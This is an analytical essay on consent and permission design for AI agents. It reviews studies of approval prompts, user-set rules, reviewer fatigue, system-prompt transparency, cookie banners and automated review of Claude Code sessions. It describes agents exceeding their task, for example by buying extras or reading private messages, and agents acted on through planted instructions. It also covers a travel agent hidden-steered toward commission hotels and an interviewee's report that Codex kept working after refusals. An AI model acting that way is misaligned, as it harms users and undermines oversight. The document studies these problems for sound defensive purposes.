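Android later adopted a compromise that iPhones already used. The phone asks the first time an app wants a certain kind of data, then applies the same answer from then on. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested how well the first answer predicts later ones. For about a month in 2016, 131 people's phones asked them up to once a day whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. People wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests. This may overstate their opposition, because their answers did not affect the phone, so they lost nothing by refusing.

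A person's first answer about an app and a kind of data matched their later answers about 84% of the time. The older system, which granted everything at installation, matched people's wishes only 25% of the time. First answers predicted later ones much better for some people than for others. Just over half of people (53%) allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, and their first answers were right for 93% of later requests. The others took circumstances into account, such as whether the app was visible, and their first answers were right for only 64%.

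Wijesekera and colleagues then trained software to predict the answers. It made the decision when it was confident and asked the user when it was not, and it agreed with users 96.8% of the time. Another version never asked the user and relied instead on other people's decisions, the circumstances of the request and the user's habits, such as how they locked their phone. It was right 75% of the time for a typical user, but only 56% of the time for people whose answers depended on circumstances.

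A traveller's first answer to an agent could go wrong in the same way if permission to find a client's invitation also lets the agent look up what the traveller paid for their last hotel.

### Making people look

People have to read the few prompts they see, which gets harder with repetition, but designers can force them to pause. Bravo-Lillo and others found that only 14% of people noticed a change in a familiar dialog. They also tested dialogs that delayed people or made them interact with the important text before continuing, and those people were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. Even three times 14% would leave more than half of people missing the change, and the experiment took place in a single session, so it didn't test whether the benefit lasts.

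A forced pause of five seconds on each of 100 prompts a day also adds more than eight minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. People who resent the delay may look at another window until they can click the button.

Changing a warning's appearance is less intrusive, and it slowed the decline in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment. But a coding agent can show as many prompts in a few minutes as those students saw in a day, and the novelty may wear off faster at that rate. Varied designs could also make fake prompts harder to recognise, because genuine ones would have no familiar look.

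### Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

Layout affects people's answers as well as their attention. Some of the clearest evidence comes from cookie banners, which ask visitors whether a website may track them. In 2019, Christine Utz and others reported experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that nudged people towards accepting also had a large effect.

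In a much smaller experiment with 40 people, published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and others found that removing the refuse button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

If a company can raise its consent rate by more than 20 points by hiding the option to refuse, many of the clicks it records reflect the design of the prompt rather than users' views on advertising. A travel company could steer bookings the same way by giving "book now" a large button and putting "see other hotels" behind a menu.

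Farronato, Fradkin and Lin find that improving banner design brings much smaller gains than letting people consent once in the browser, which saves them the time of answering the same question on every site.

Apple's tracking prompt shows that many people will refuse when refusing is easy. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission through a prompt that Apple designed before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has one button to allow tracking and another to ask the app not to track. Developers can add a reason for tracking, but they can't move the refuse button to another page or withhold features from people who refuse. Analytics companies disagree about how many people refuse, partly because they count different groups, but even their lower estimates are around half.

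The user's answer to the prompt also serves as a standing rule, because it covers the app's later tracking. Users can set the phone to refuse all such requests without showing them.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that people understood the question. Apple, which sells advertising itself, chose the unappealing word "track" for the prompt. For the first few months, it opted people in to its own personalised advertisements by default. When it began asking for consent in September 2021, it presented the choice differently from the prompt it required other developers to use. Research has also linked the tracking policy to business closures and higher prices, which a person deciding about one app is unlikely to consider. Responses to the prompt are therefore better evidence that people will express a preference than that they have weighed its consequences.

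### Rules that users write

Agents do many things besides tracking people, so a user would need several rules. Yan tested whether people without software backgrounds could protect themselves by writing such rules. The study divided 113 people into three groups. One was the group of 34 described earlier, who decided whether to approve each action and had mixed success at refusing overreach.

All participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished planning a trip. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. For 44 people, a language model screened the actions first, allowed eight and referred ten to the user. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending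 or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule they could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", and no option was preselected.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
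| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model screening (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in every group.

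The 53.9% understates how well the screening model did, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the users, who then approved nearly half of them. If the software had refused everything the model referred, it would have blocked all of the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. The model judged each of the 18 actions only once, so these results don't establish how often it would miss overreach in general.

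The 35 people mostly used their rules to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They faced 245 overreach actions, of which the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to them, and they approved 133 and refused 66. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had therefore approved 133 when asked.

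Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Before the simulated day, people judged two examples from each category. In 66 of 140 cases, the people who later set rules gave different answers to the two examples, so no single answer suited the category. They chose "ask" as the rule in 53 of these cases. For example, someone may want an agent to pay a small fee for a task they assigned but not to buy extras. A narrower rule, such as "spend up to £700 on a hotel near Canary Wharf", would be easier to commit to than one about all spending.

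The missed opportunity was clearer for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing anything necessary. But people could not know in advance what the agent would do, and only ten of the 35 chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask", which did them little good, because 17 of them agreed when the agent asked to read their private messages.

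The high approval rate among people with rules is harder to explain. Those most opposed to an agent reading their messages had probably chosen "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't account for the whole difference, because even when those who chose "never" are counted, the agent read the messages of 19 of 35 people with rules, compared with 12 of 34 people who were asked to approve each action.

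Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have trusted the agent more because it asked less often. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The earlier preferences were a weak defence. People in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they were asked about that were of a kind they had earlier said an agent should never take.

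The rules also prevented fewer interruptions than they appear to in the table. Five of the 18 actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. Someone who chose "ask" for every category would have seen 13 prompts, and people's choices removed only about two of those. Setting the rules also took time, and the total time was not reliably lower than when people were asked to approve every action. The rules might save more time over months of use, since people would set them only once.

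Participants in all three groups reported similar levels of control, so a company that relied on these ratings would not have known that one design blocked much less overreach.

Yan assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to even out the group sizes. Only 16 of the 35 people in that group came from the original assignment. In the original sample, the gap between people with rules and people who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But a group of 16 is small, and the 95% interval ran from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

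The short, simulated session is a greater limitation. Participants took about 11 minutes on average and used imaginary money and messages, and it is easier to approve a lounge pass when nobody will be charged for it. Some may also have wanted the extras the agent offered. The groups also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and which actions needed one. The study is good evidence that this set of rules did not strengthen people's decisions in a short simulation, but it can't show that rules fail in general.

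Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it, and proposing narrower rules based on their repeated answers. Someone who always lets the agent message the same colleague could set a rule allowing those messages and still review messages to strangers. For actions that can be undone, the software could proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels.

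People also need to be able to withdraw permissions they have granted. In Michael and Roesner's tests of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not use the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

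### Predicting the user's answer

If people are reluctant to write rules, software could try to infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each scenario, participants chose one of four answers to whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool: always, just this time, not this time or never. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did not need.

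No participant granted exactly the permissions the tasks required, and people overshared more often than they undershared. They shared 78% of the unnecessary items they mistakenly thought were necessary, and still shared 38% of those they correctly identified as unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues then combined two ways of predicting people's decisions. A language model looked for patterns in each person's earlier answers, and another program used the answers of similar people. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% in the quarter of cases where confidence was highest. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person and 77.7% with answers from one to four scenarios.

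These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested the predictions only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of people's answers were "just this time" or "not this time", which may be harder to predict. Of the answers in the test, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. Such a program would have protected no data, but it would have been right more often than the combined model was without any earlier answers. The full model still shared 15% of the data that people had said it should never share.

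People disagreed most about some of the most sensitive data, such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, and least about their music listening history. Predictions based on other people's answers are therefore likely to be least accurate where mistakes matter most. An accurate prediction may also repeat the user's own mistake. If a traveller habitually gives booking sites a passport number for domestic flights, software that learns the habit will also share the number.

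The confident predictions could still reduce interruptions, but they covered only a quarter of the decisions in the test. The software would have to ask users about the other three-quarters or make more errors.

### How often to ask

Asking about more actions could make an agent less safe if it exhausts the person answering. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then starts to miss some:

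Chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

Here *n* is the number of actions the reviewer has examined so far, and *C* is the number they can examine before tiring. The formula applies once *n* exceeds *C*, and the chance never falls below 20%. A language model, with fixed rules for clear cases, scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent. Turan then varied the score at which the software asked the reviewer.

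| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a reviewer to check fewer actions can catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer tires after 25 actions and dangerous actions are spread evenly. If they examine all 125 actions, the formula gives an average catch rate of 48%. If they examine only 80 (64% of the total), they catch about 65% of the dangerous actions they see. Asking less is then safer as long as those 80 include at least three-quarters of the dangerous actions. A random 80 would include 64% of them on average, so the software needs to be only moderately better than chance at recognising danger.

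This conclusion depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. About two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in most people's ordinary use, so the figures in the table are not estimates of real risk. The direction of the result is still plausible, because Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so the simulation's assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect is too optimistic.

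Someone also has to decide which actions count as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately about the 125 actions. Software that asks fewer questions has to apply one standard of risk, which its user may not share.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

A prompt works best when the user knows the answer and the screen shows what they are deciding. Users can answer questions about a £640 hotel, a named recipient or a file the agent wants to delete because they know their budget, which colleague should receive the message and whether they still need the file. They are less able to judge whether a booking tool needs their passport number or what a script will do when it runs. In those cases, the software should find out more before asking, or refuse the action if it can't.

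Even a well-designed prompt about an action can fail to reveal the instruction behind it. If the travel company has told its agent to leave out hotels that don't pay commission, the agent does so when it draws up the list, before it asks about booking anything. No prompt appears at that point because leaving a hotel off a list does not spend money, send a message or delete anything.

Standing rules have the same gap. A rule about "spending money" covers both booking the best hotel and booking the one that pays the most commission. A traveller who chose "never" would get no hotel, and one who chose "ask" would see only the hotel the agent had selected.

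More detailed approval screens, like those Hossain and colleagues tested, can reveal that an agent has strayed from its task, but they may not expose an agent that is favouring partner companies, because it may appear to be doing exactly what the traveller asked.

The company could show the traveller the instruction beside the list of hotels: "We show only hotels that pay us commission. Search all hotels instead?" That question is as plain as Apple's, and most travellers could answer it without reading anything else. But Apple can require other companies' apps to ask its question because it controls the phones they run on. A travel company that writes both the instructions and the prompts has little reason to ask travellers whether they want to search all hotels.

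## Surveys and interviews about what users want and believe

A travel company is more likely to reveal its agent's instructions if customers demand it. When researchers ask, most people say they want to see such instructions and have some influence over them. But people have long said that understanding privacy policies is important, and most still don't read them.

### A survey about system prompts

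Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants for studies. All were fluent in English and had used conversational AI. They came from 19 countries, though more than half were from the UK or the US. About two-thirds had a university degree and 44% used AI every day, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

The researchers explained what system prompts are and that users don't see them, then asked participants whether they had already known. Only 11.9% said they had been unaware that such prompts exist, while 43.1% said they had known and 45.0% said they had suspected it. People can easily claim to have suspected something after hearing it explained, so the true share who had never thought about it may be higher.

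Participants then read extracts from real prompts and rated their possible benefits and risks, including the risk that a prompt puts a company's goals ahead of the user's needs. The researchers asked whether participants wanted insight into system prompts only after this exercise. Of the participants, 67.9% answered "yes", 21.1% "depends" and 11.0% "no". The paper's headline figure, that 89% want some transparency, combines the "yes" and "depends" answers. Some who answered "depends" wanted to see the prompt when the AI handled sensitive data or gave legal, medical or financial advice. Others wanted to see it after the AI had refused an innocent request.

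Participants chose an average of 5.1 reasons for wanting transparency and 1.6 reasons against it. Their main personal objections were that it would give them too much information and wouldn't be practical. 72.5% accepted the general argument for secrecy that attackers could exploit published prompts, and 57% accepted that users could misuse them. At least 61% must therefore have wanted some transparency while accepting that it creates a security risk. Participants were least concerned about companies' brands and legal liability.

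The 97 people who wanted some transparency chose the moments when they would like to be told, and a format for each moment.

| Moment | Share who chose it | Most popular format at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 60% | Summary (33%) |
| System update | 55% | Notice of the update (28%) |
| In the settings, on demand | 55% | Full prompt (47%) |
| Switching models | 49% | Summary (25%) |
| New session | 44% | Summary (26%) |
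| After the prompt causes an unwanted answer | 33% | Full prompt (28%) |
| New chat | 29% | Summary (39%) |
| During a chat | 19% | Full prompt (39%) |

Across all disclosure moments, participants chose the full prompt in 27.0% of format choices and a summary of the whole prompt in 22.8%. These are shares of 333 choices, not of people, so more than 27% of participants may have wanted the full prompt. Participants tended to prefer a summary when the product would interrupt them to show it, and the full prompt when they would look for it themselves. The researchers illustrated disclosure at first use, the most popular moment, with a cookie banner, which most internet users are used to dismissing.

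Neumann and colleagues also report that 78.9% wanted some influence over system prompts. This figure includes eight people who answered "unsure", though they may have been unsure only about what kind of influence they wanted. The most popular option was setting preferences without editing the prompt directly (20.2%), followed by choosing between ready-made options (14.7%). Only 8.3% wanted unrestricted editing. One participant said, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI". A traveller might similarly prefer a setting called "compare all hotels" to editing 10,000 words of instructions.

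The survey was about chatbots, and people might answer differently about agents. When participants chose specific topics to hear about, they chose deployment and operation least often (7.6% of choices). That topic includes the tools an AI system can use, and it may matter more than any other when an agent has access to a payment card.

### How programmers say they supervise agents

Programmers who use coding agents have more experience of supervising AI than most chatbot users. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a larger group recognised the same patterns. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and the interviewees' networks, so people with strong opinions about agents may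 be overrepresented.

In the survey of 115 people, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. One interviewee understood the agent's output but not what happened "under the hood". Of those surveyed, 62.6% doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people must have reported both full understanding and such doubts. To understand what their agents did, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning.

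Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But in answer to a later question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed to pay close attention without also saying that they read the requests carefully.

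People decided what to allow mainly by how risky a request seemed and whether it suited the task. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the computer. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task.

These rules of thumb are sensible but work badly against planted instructions. Read-only access feels safe because the agent can't change anything, but agents come across planted instructions by reading. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, sending a file to the auditor fully matched the task.

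While an agent worked, 69.2% of respondents would interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. About half (52.3%) checked the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring. Most paid more attention to important or risky work, but deadlines reduced attention. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. They could not tell whether it was still complying with their refusals.

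When Salerno and colleagues asked what people would change, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, such as an audit log, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or only partly reviewed the reasoning that agents already displayed, because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information to read.

### What people say about privacy policies

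Many people evidently protect their data without reading privacy policies. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 37.6% of internet users in 2025 said they read these policies before sharing personal data, up 1.7 percentage points from 2023 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus lags EU average in online data protection habits*, 2026). Many more (58.8%) had refused to let companies use their data for advertising (The Brussels Times, *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025*). In Ireland, the national statistics office, the CSO, found that 33% read the policies, and that since 2023 users had become more likely to restrict access to their data but less likely to read policies.

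Most American adults say they don't regularly read privacy policies before agreeing to them. In 2019, only 9% told the Pew Research Center that they always did, and another 13% said they often did. In a later Pew survey, 56% said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading, and 69% saw privacy policies as just something to get past, according to MediaPost's *Many Americans Still Don't Know What Companies Do With Their Data*. People may read even less than they report, since software shoppers rarely opened a licence when researchers tracked their browsing.

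Axios' *Privacy policies are read by an aging few* (2019) reports on another American survey, in which 87% said it was important to understand a company's privacy policy clearly before signing up. According to SurveyMonkey, which ran the poll with Axios, 53% of these people said they accepted terms without reading them most or all of the time. Nearly half of all respondents (0.87 × 53% = 46%) therefore said that understanding was important but usually didn't read the terms. Among people who said it was not important, 83% usually accepted without reading, so the stated wish does seem to be related to behaviour, or at least to how people describe it.

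When eco, a German internet industry association, asked people in Germany why they didn't read policies in full, 66% said the policies were too long, and 55% said they assumed they had to agree anyway to use the service. Only 12% gave trust in the provider as a reason. Most of these people might still want to know what a policy contains, even though they see little point in reading it.

### Why people might want text they won't read

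Survey participants who say they want transparency about system prompts may not care much about it in practice. Saying "yes" commits them to nothing, and someone who has just rated the risks of hidden prompts may feel that they should say it. Participants most often wanted disclosure at first use, when people usually want to get on with using the product. Programmers have also asked for more information about their agents while ignoring some of what they already get.

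Alternatively, people may want the text to be available to critics, and to themselves after something goes wrong, much as they keep receipts they rarely read. This would explain why some participants wanted to see the prompt after a refusal, why so many preferred the full version in the settings, and why programmers wanted audit logs. It explains the popularity of first use less well. The survey also offers little evidence about critics, because Neumann and colleagues asked participants about their own access, not whether they wanted journalists or inspectors to read prompts for them.

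In the earlier London trip example, a traveller could reasonably skip the agent's instructions before booking and still want access to them later. Reading them before each trip cost $5 and was worth $4. If the traveller reads them only after a bad booking, which happens on one trip in 50, the expected cost falls to 10 cents per trip. Reading them then is too late to prevent the $400 loss, but if it gives the traveller a one-in-ten chance of getting the money back, the expected benefit is 80 cents per trip (1/50 × $400 × 1/10).

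This works only if the traveller realises that something went wrong and if the company has kept the instructions that applied on the day of the booking.

People who say they want to see an agent's instructions may have no real interest in reading them, or may want them only for when something goes wrong. Researchers could test this by putting a link to the instructions in a travel app and randomly giving some travellers an obviously bad result, such as a hotel in the wrong part of London, which they would correct before anyone paid. Hardly anyone in either group should open the link if the first explanation is right, while many more people should open it after the bad result if the second is right. More records of people ignoring text before they agree to it wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that few people will read it then.

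Finding out whether people value access for critics would require a different experiment. Researchers could offer travellers a choice of similar apps, two of which cost £2 more than the others. One of these would let independent inspectors read its instructions, and the other would show them only to the customer. People who paid for the inspected app would show that they value having someone else read the instructions. A refusal to pay would be harder to interpret, since some people may believe that companies should disclose their instructions for free.

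### Feeling in control

Companies may also ask users whether a consent design makes them feel in control. After the simulated day in Yan's study, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7: that they felt in control, understood what each decision allowed, were often unsure of their choices, found the process hard work, and would use the design with a real assistant. People reported high control under all three designs, although those with standing rules blocked the least overreach. None of the five ratings differed reliably between people with standing rules and either other group, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

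The participants had some reason to feel in control, because the agent obeyed their answers. Their ratings therefore reflected whether they felt they were making the decisions, and they could feel that way even if their decisions protected them badly.

People can also feel in control when a safeguard doesn't work. A user who never looked in the drafts folder would not have noticed that Claude's "Needs approval" setting had failed.

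Yan's participants gave their ratings before they saw a list of everything the agent had done. On the study's final screen, they were then asked to mark each action as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This question is closer than the ratings to the one about regret in the spyware experiment, and a company could combine it with a count of the planted requests users refused. Users could still judge only what the agent did, unless the screen also showed what the agent had left out.

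## Evidence on protections that do not require users to read

Other people or software can protect a traveller who never reads the agent's instructions. A law can forbid the worst instructions, an expert can read them, a browser can answer routine questions, and an automatic check can stop a harmful action. The evidence for these protections varies a lot in quality, and the best of it is about credit cards.

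### Limits on credit card fees

In 2009 the US Congress passed the CARD Act, which limited credit card fees and also required new disclosures, so economists could compare the two approaches in one market. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, used records of 160 million accounts at eight large banks. The Act did not cover small business cards, which banks issue and market in much the same way as consumer cards. The researchers could therefore estimate its effect as

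Effect of the law = change for consumer cards − change for small business cards

The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of card, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. It works only if the two would have kept moving in parallel without the law, as they had before it.

From February 2010, banks could not charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless they had opted in to the fee. From August, the fee for a first late payment was generally limited to $25. Over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero, mostly because banks kept processing the transactions and stopped charging for them. Total fees fell by an amount equal to 5.3% of balances for people with credit scores below 660 and 0.5% for everyone else. The average reduction, weighted by how much each group borrowed, was 1.6% of balances, or $11.9 billion a year on the $744 billion that Americans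 owed on their cards.

The disclosure on monthly statements told customers how long they would take to clear their debt with minimum payments, and how much they would need to pay each month to clear it in three years. The share of accounts paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Even if everyone who switched had previously been paying nothing, they would have saved $24 a year each, or at most $57 million across the market, while the fee limits saved about 200 times as much.

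The comparison is a little unfair to the disclosure, because many people who bank online never open the statement that contains it. Banks could also have recovered the lost fees by charging more interest. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that they did not, although the data can't rule out that they recovered up to 61% of the money. Even if banks across the market recovered that much, customers would still be more than $4 billion a year better off.

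The Act's limits on raising interest rates hurt some customers, according to *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025), which used a statistical model of the market. Average prices fell, and borrowers as a group gained at every level of credit score. But because lenders could no longer raise rates for customers who turned out to be risky, they charged more at the cheap end of the market. Among subprime borrowers (those with low credit scores), prices rose above what over 30% of the safest were willing to pay. The overall gains depended on lenders already having large profit margins.

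Agarwal and colleagues argue that capping a fee lowers customers' total costs only if competition is weak and customers tend to overlook the fee. Hidden hotel commissions meet the second condition. If a law banned them, a travel app might add a booking fee, and travellers who had always ignored its recommendations would then pay more.

The over-limit rule still relied on consent, but a customer who ignored the bank's letters no longer paid a fee. A law could similarly require travel apps to compare all hotels unless the traveller chooses otherwise.

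### Unfair terms in the European Union

The EU's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) protects customers from unfair terms in companies' standard contracts, even if they haven't read them. A term that the customer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes "a significant imbalance" in the parties' rights and obligations to the customer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the customer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without that term.

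The directive lists terms that may be unfair, and two of them could appear in the small print for an AI agent. One binds customers to terms they had no real opportunity to read before agreeing. The other lets the company change the features of its service without a valid reason.

Courts can't use the directive to judge whether a price is fair or to review the main subject of the contract, as long as the wording is plain. The directive also covers only contractual terms, and an instruction to list partner hotels first is probably not one, because the company gives it to the agent and the customer never agrees to it. A court might therefore strike out a clause that lets the company "adjust recommendations at its discretion" but leave the instruction in place. A separate EU rule against undisclosed payment for higher places in search results is closer to the traveller's problem, but it only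 requires disclosure.

Unfair terms have also persisted under the directive. A study by Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak identified several terms then used by digital services that are almost always unfair (Amsterdam Law School, 2021). They recommended a blacklist and stronger sanctions, among other things (European Parliament, *Update the Unfair Contract Terms directive for digital services*, 2021). The European Commission later cited an automated review of 35 popular websites that also found problematic terms, such as clauses letting companies change or end the contract on their own (Freshfields, *digital fitness check and digital fairness act part 5 unfair contract terms*). These findings don't show how many unfair terms there would be without the directive, so the evidence is much weaker than for the credit card limits.

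Fines are now larger in some cases. When national authorities act together against a company operating across borders, they must be able to fine it at least 4% of its annual turnover in the countries concerned. In the earlier hotel-steering example, the company would be deterred only by a cost of more than $1.5 million. A 4% fine would exceed that amount only if the company's turnover in those countries were above $37.5 million.

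### Expert readers

The directive also lets consumer organisations ask a court or public authority to rule on standard terms, so one expert can protect customers who read nothing. The informed minority of customers protects others only if the seller fears losing that minority's business.

Having an expert read the instructions also takes far less time than having every customer read them. If 10,000 customers each spent 40 minutes on an agent's instructions, that would take about 6,700 hours. An inspector who read a new version every week would need 35 hours a year, and less if most edits changed only a few lines.

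Volunteers already read licences and privacy policies on behalf of other users. Since 2012, contributors to the project Terms of Service; Didn't Read have picked out important clauses and graded services from A to E. A grade helps people who look it up, and may help others if bad publicity leads the company to change its terms. But volunteers can't grade most system prompts because they can't read them.

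To judge an agent, an expert would need a file containing the current prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill files and any system messages from the model's developer, with the time of every edit and a record of which customers got which version. xAI's published prompts lacked the lines the company later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, so the expert would also have to check that the file matched what the model received.

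Reading prompts wouldn't be enough, because people who read Grok's could not reliably predict its answers. An inspector with a working copy of the travel agent could request the same London trip 100 times with the line about partner hotels and 100 times without it, then compare the prices. This would measure the harm directly, and the company would not have to publish the prompt.

A regulator can demand this access, but a volunteer has to ask for it. A private auditor could get it by contract and publish answers to a fixed set of questions, but the company would usually pay the auditor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people who oversee an agent should not benefit from the output they approve, and the same reasoning applies to an auditor who hopes to be hired again. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether a reviewer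 catches them. A regulator could test auditors by adding a harmful instruction to some of the prompts they inspect.

### Browsers and agents that answer for the user

Software can read or answer for users, as browsers did with P3P privacy labels. P3P failed because Internet Explorer accepted false and even nonsensical labels.

Once a user switches on Global Privacy Control, their browser sends every site they visit a request not to sell or share their data. This doesn't depend on sites describing their own practices accurately. California law requires businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to opt out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

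The legal duty gives companies a reason to comply that they lacked with P3P, though outsiders often can't see whether a company has stopped selling someone's data. The signal also carries only one message, so users can't use it to instruct an AI travel agent to compare all hotels or to leave old emails alone.

An agent could in principle handle more complicated wishes, but recent experiments suggest that agents are poor at refusing. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials in which agents had to do a task, such as shopping or checking the weather, on a mock website. A cookie banner blocked the page until the agent dealt with it. They tested six models and nine banner designs, and instructed some of the agents, "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy."

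In trials where agents explicitly responded to the banner, they accepted cookies 84.5% of the time without a privacy instruction and 14.4% of the time with one. The table shows six of the nine designs.

| Banner design | Accepted, no privacy instruction | Accepted, told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No button to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
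| Ordinary banner | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequences of accepting stated | 24.6% | 2.8% |

In the earlier cookie experiments, more people consented when the refuse button was removed, and the designs that manipulate people also worked on these agents. But an agent's user doesn't see the banner, so they can't object. Saito and colleagues point out that tracking systems often treat the agent's click as permission even if it has no legal force, and that websites usually make the setting for reversing it hard to find.

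Under the deny-all instruction, GPT-4o-mini accepted the banner in 46.7% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 25.6%, while the other four models accepted it in 1.8% to 8.0%. All six models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Even an agent that accepts only 1.8% of banners has about a 60% chance of accepting at least one if it meets 50 while planning a trip, assuming that each mistake is independent (1 − 0.982⁵⁰).

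A user who wants to refuse tracking is therefore probably better off with a browser setting than with an instruction to an agent. The browser sends the same signal every time, whatever the banner looks like.

### Automatic review of an agent's actions

A company can also have software check each action before the agent takes it. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic has also compared automated and human review in real work.

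In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Automatic review also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

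Anthropic did not say that it assigned users to the two kinds of review at random. People who chose automatic review may have been more experienced, or may have used it for safer projects. Some may also have given clearer instructions, in which case the model would have classified more of the harm as harm the user had requested.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 of those with manual approval and 3,000 of those with automatic review. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged sessions with manual approval and 72 with automatic review. The result reverses like this whenever the system flags sessions with automatic review more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged either kind.

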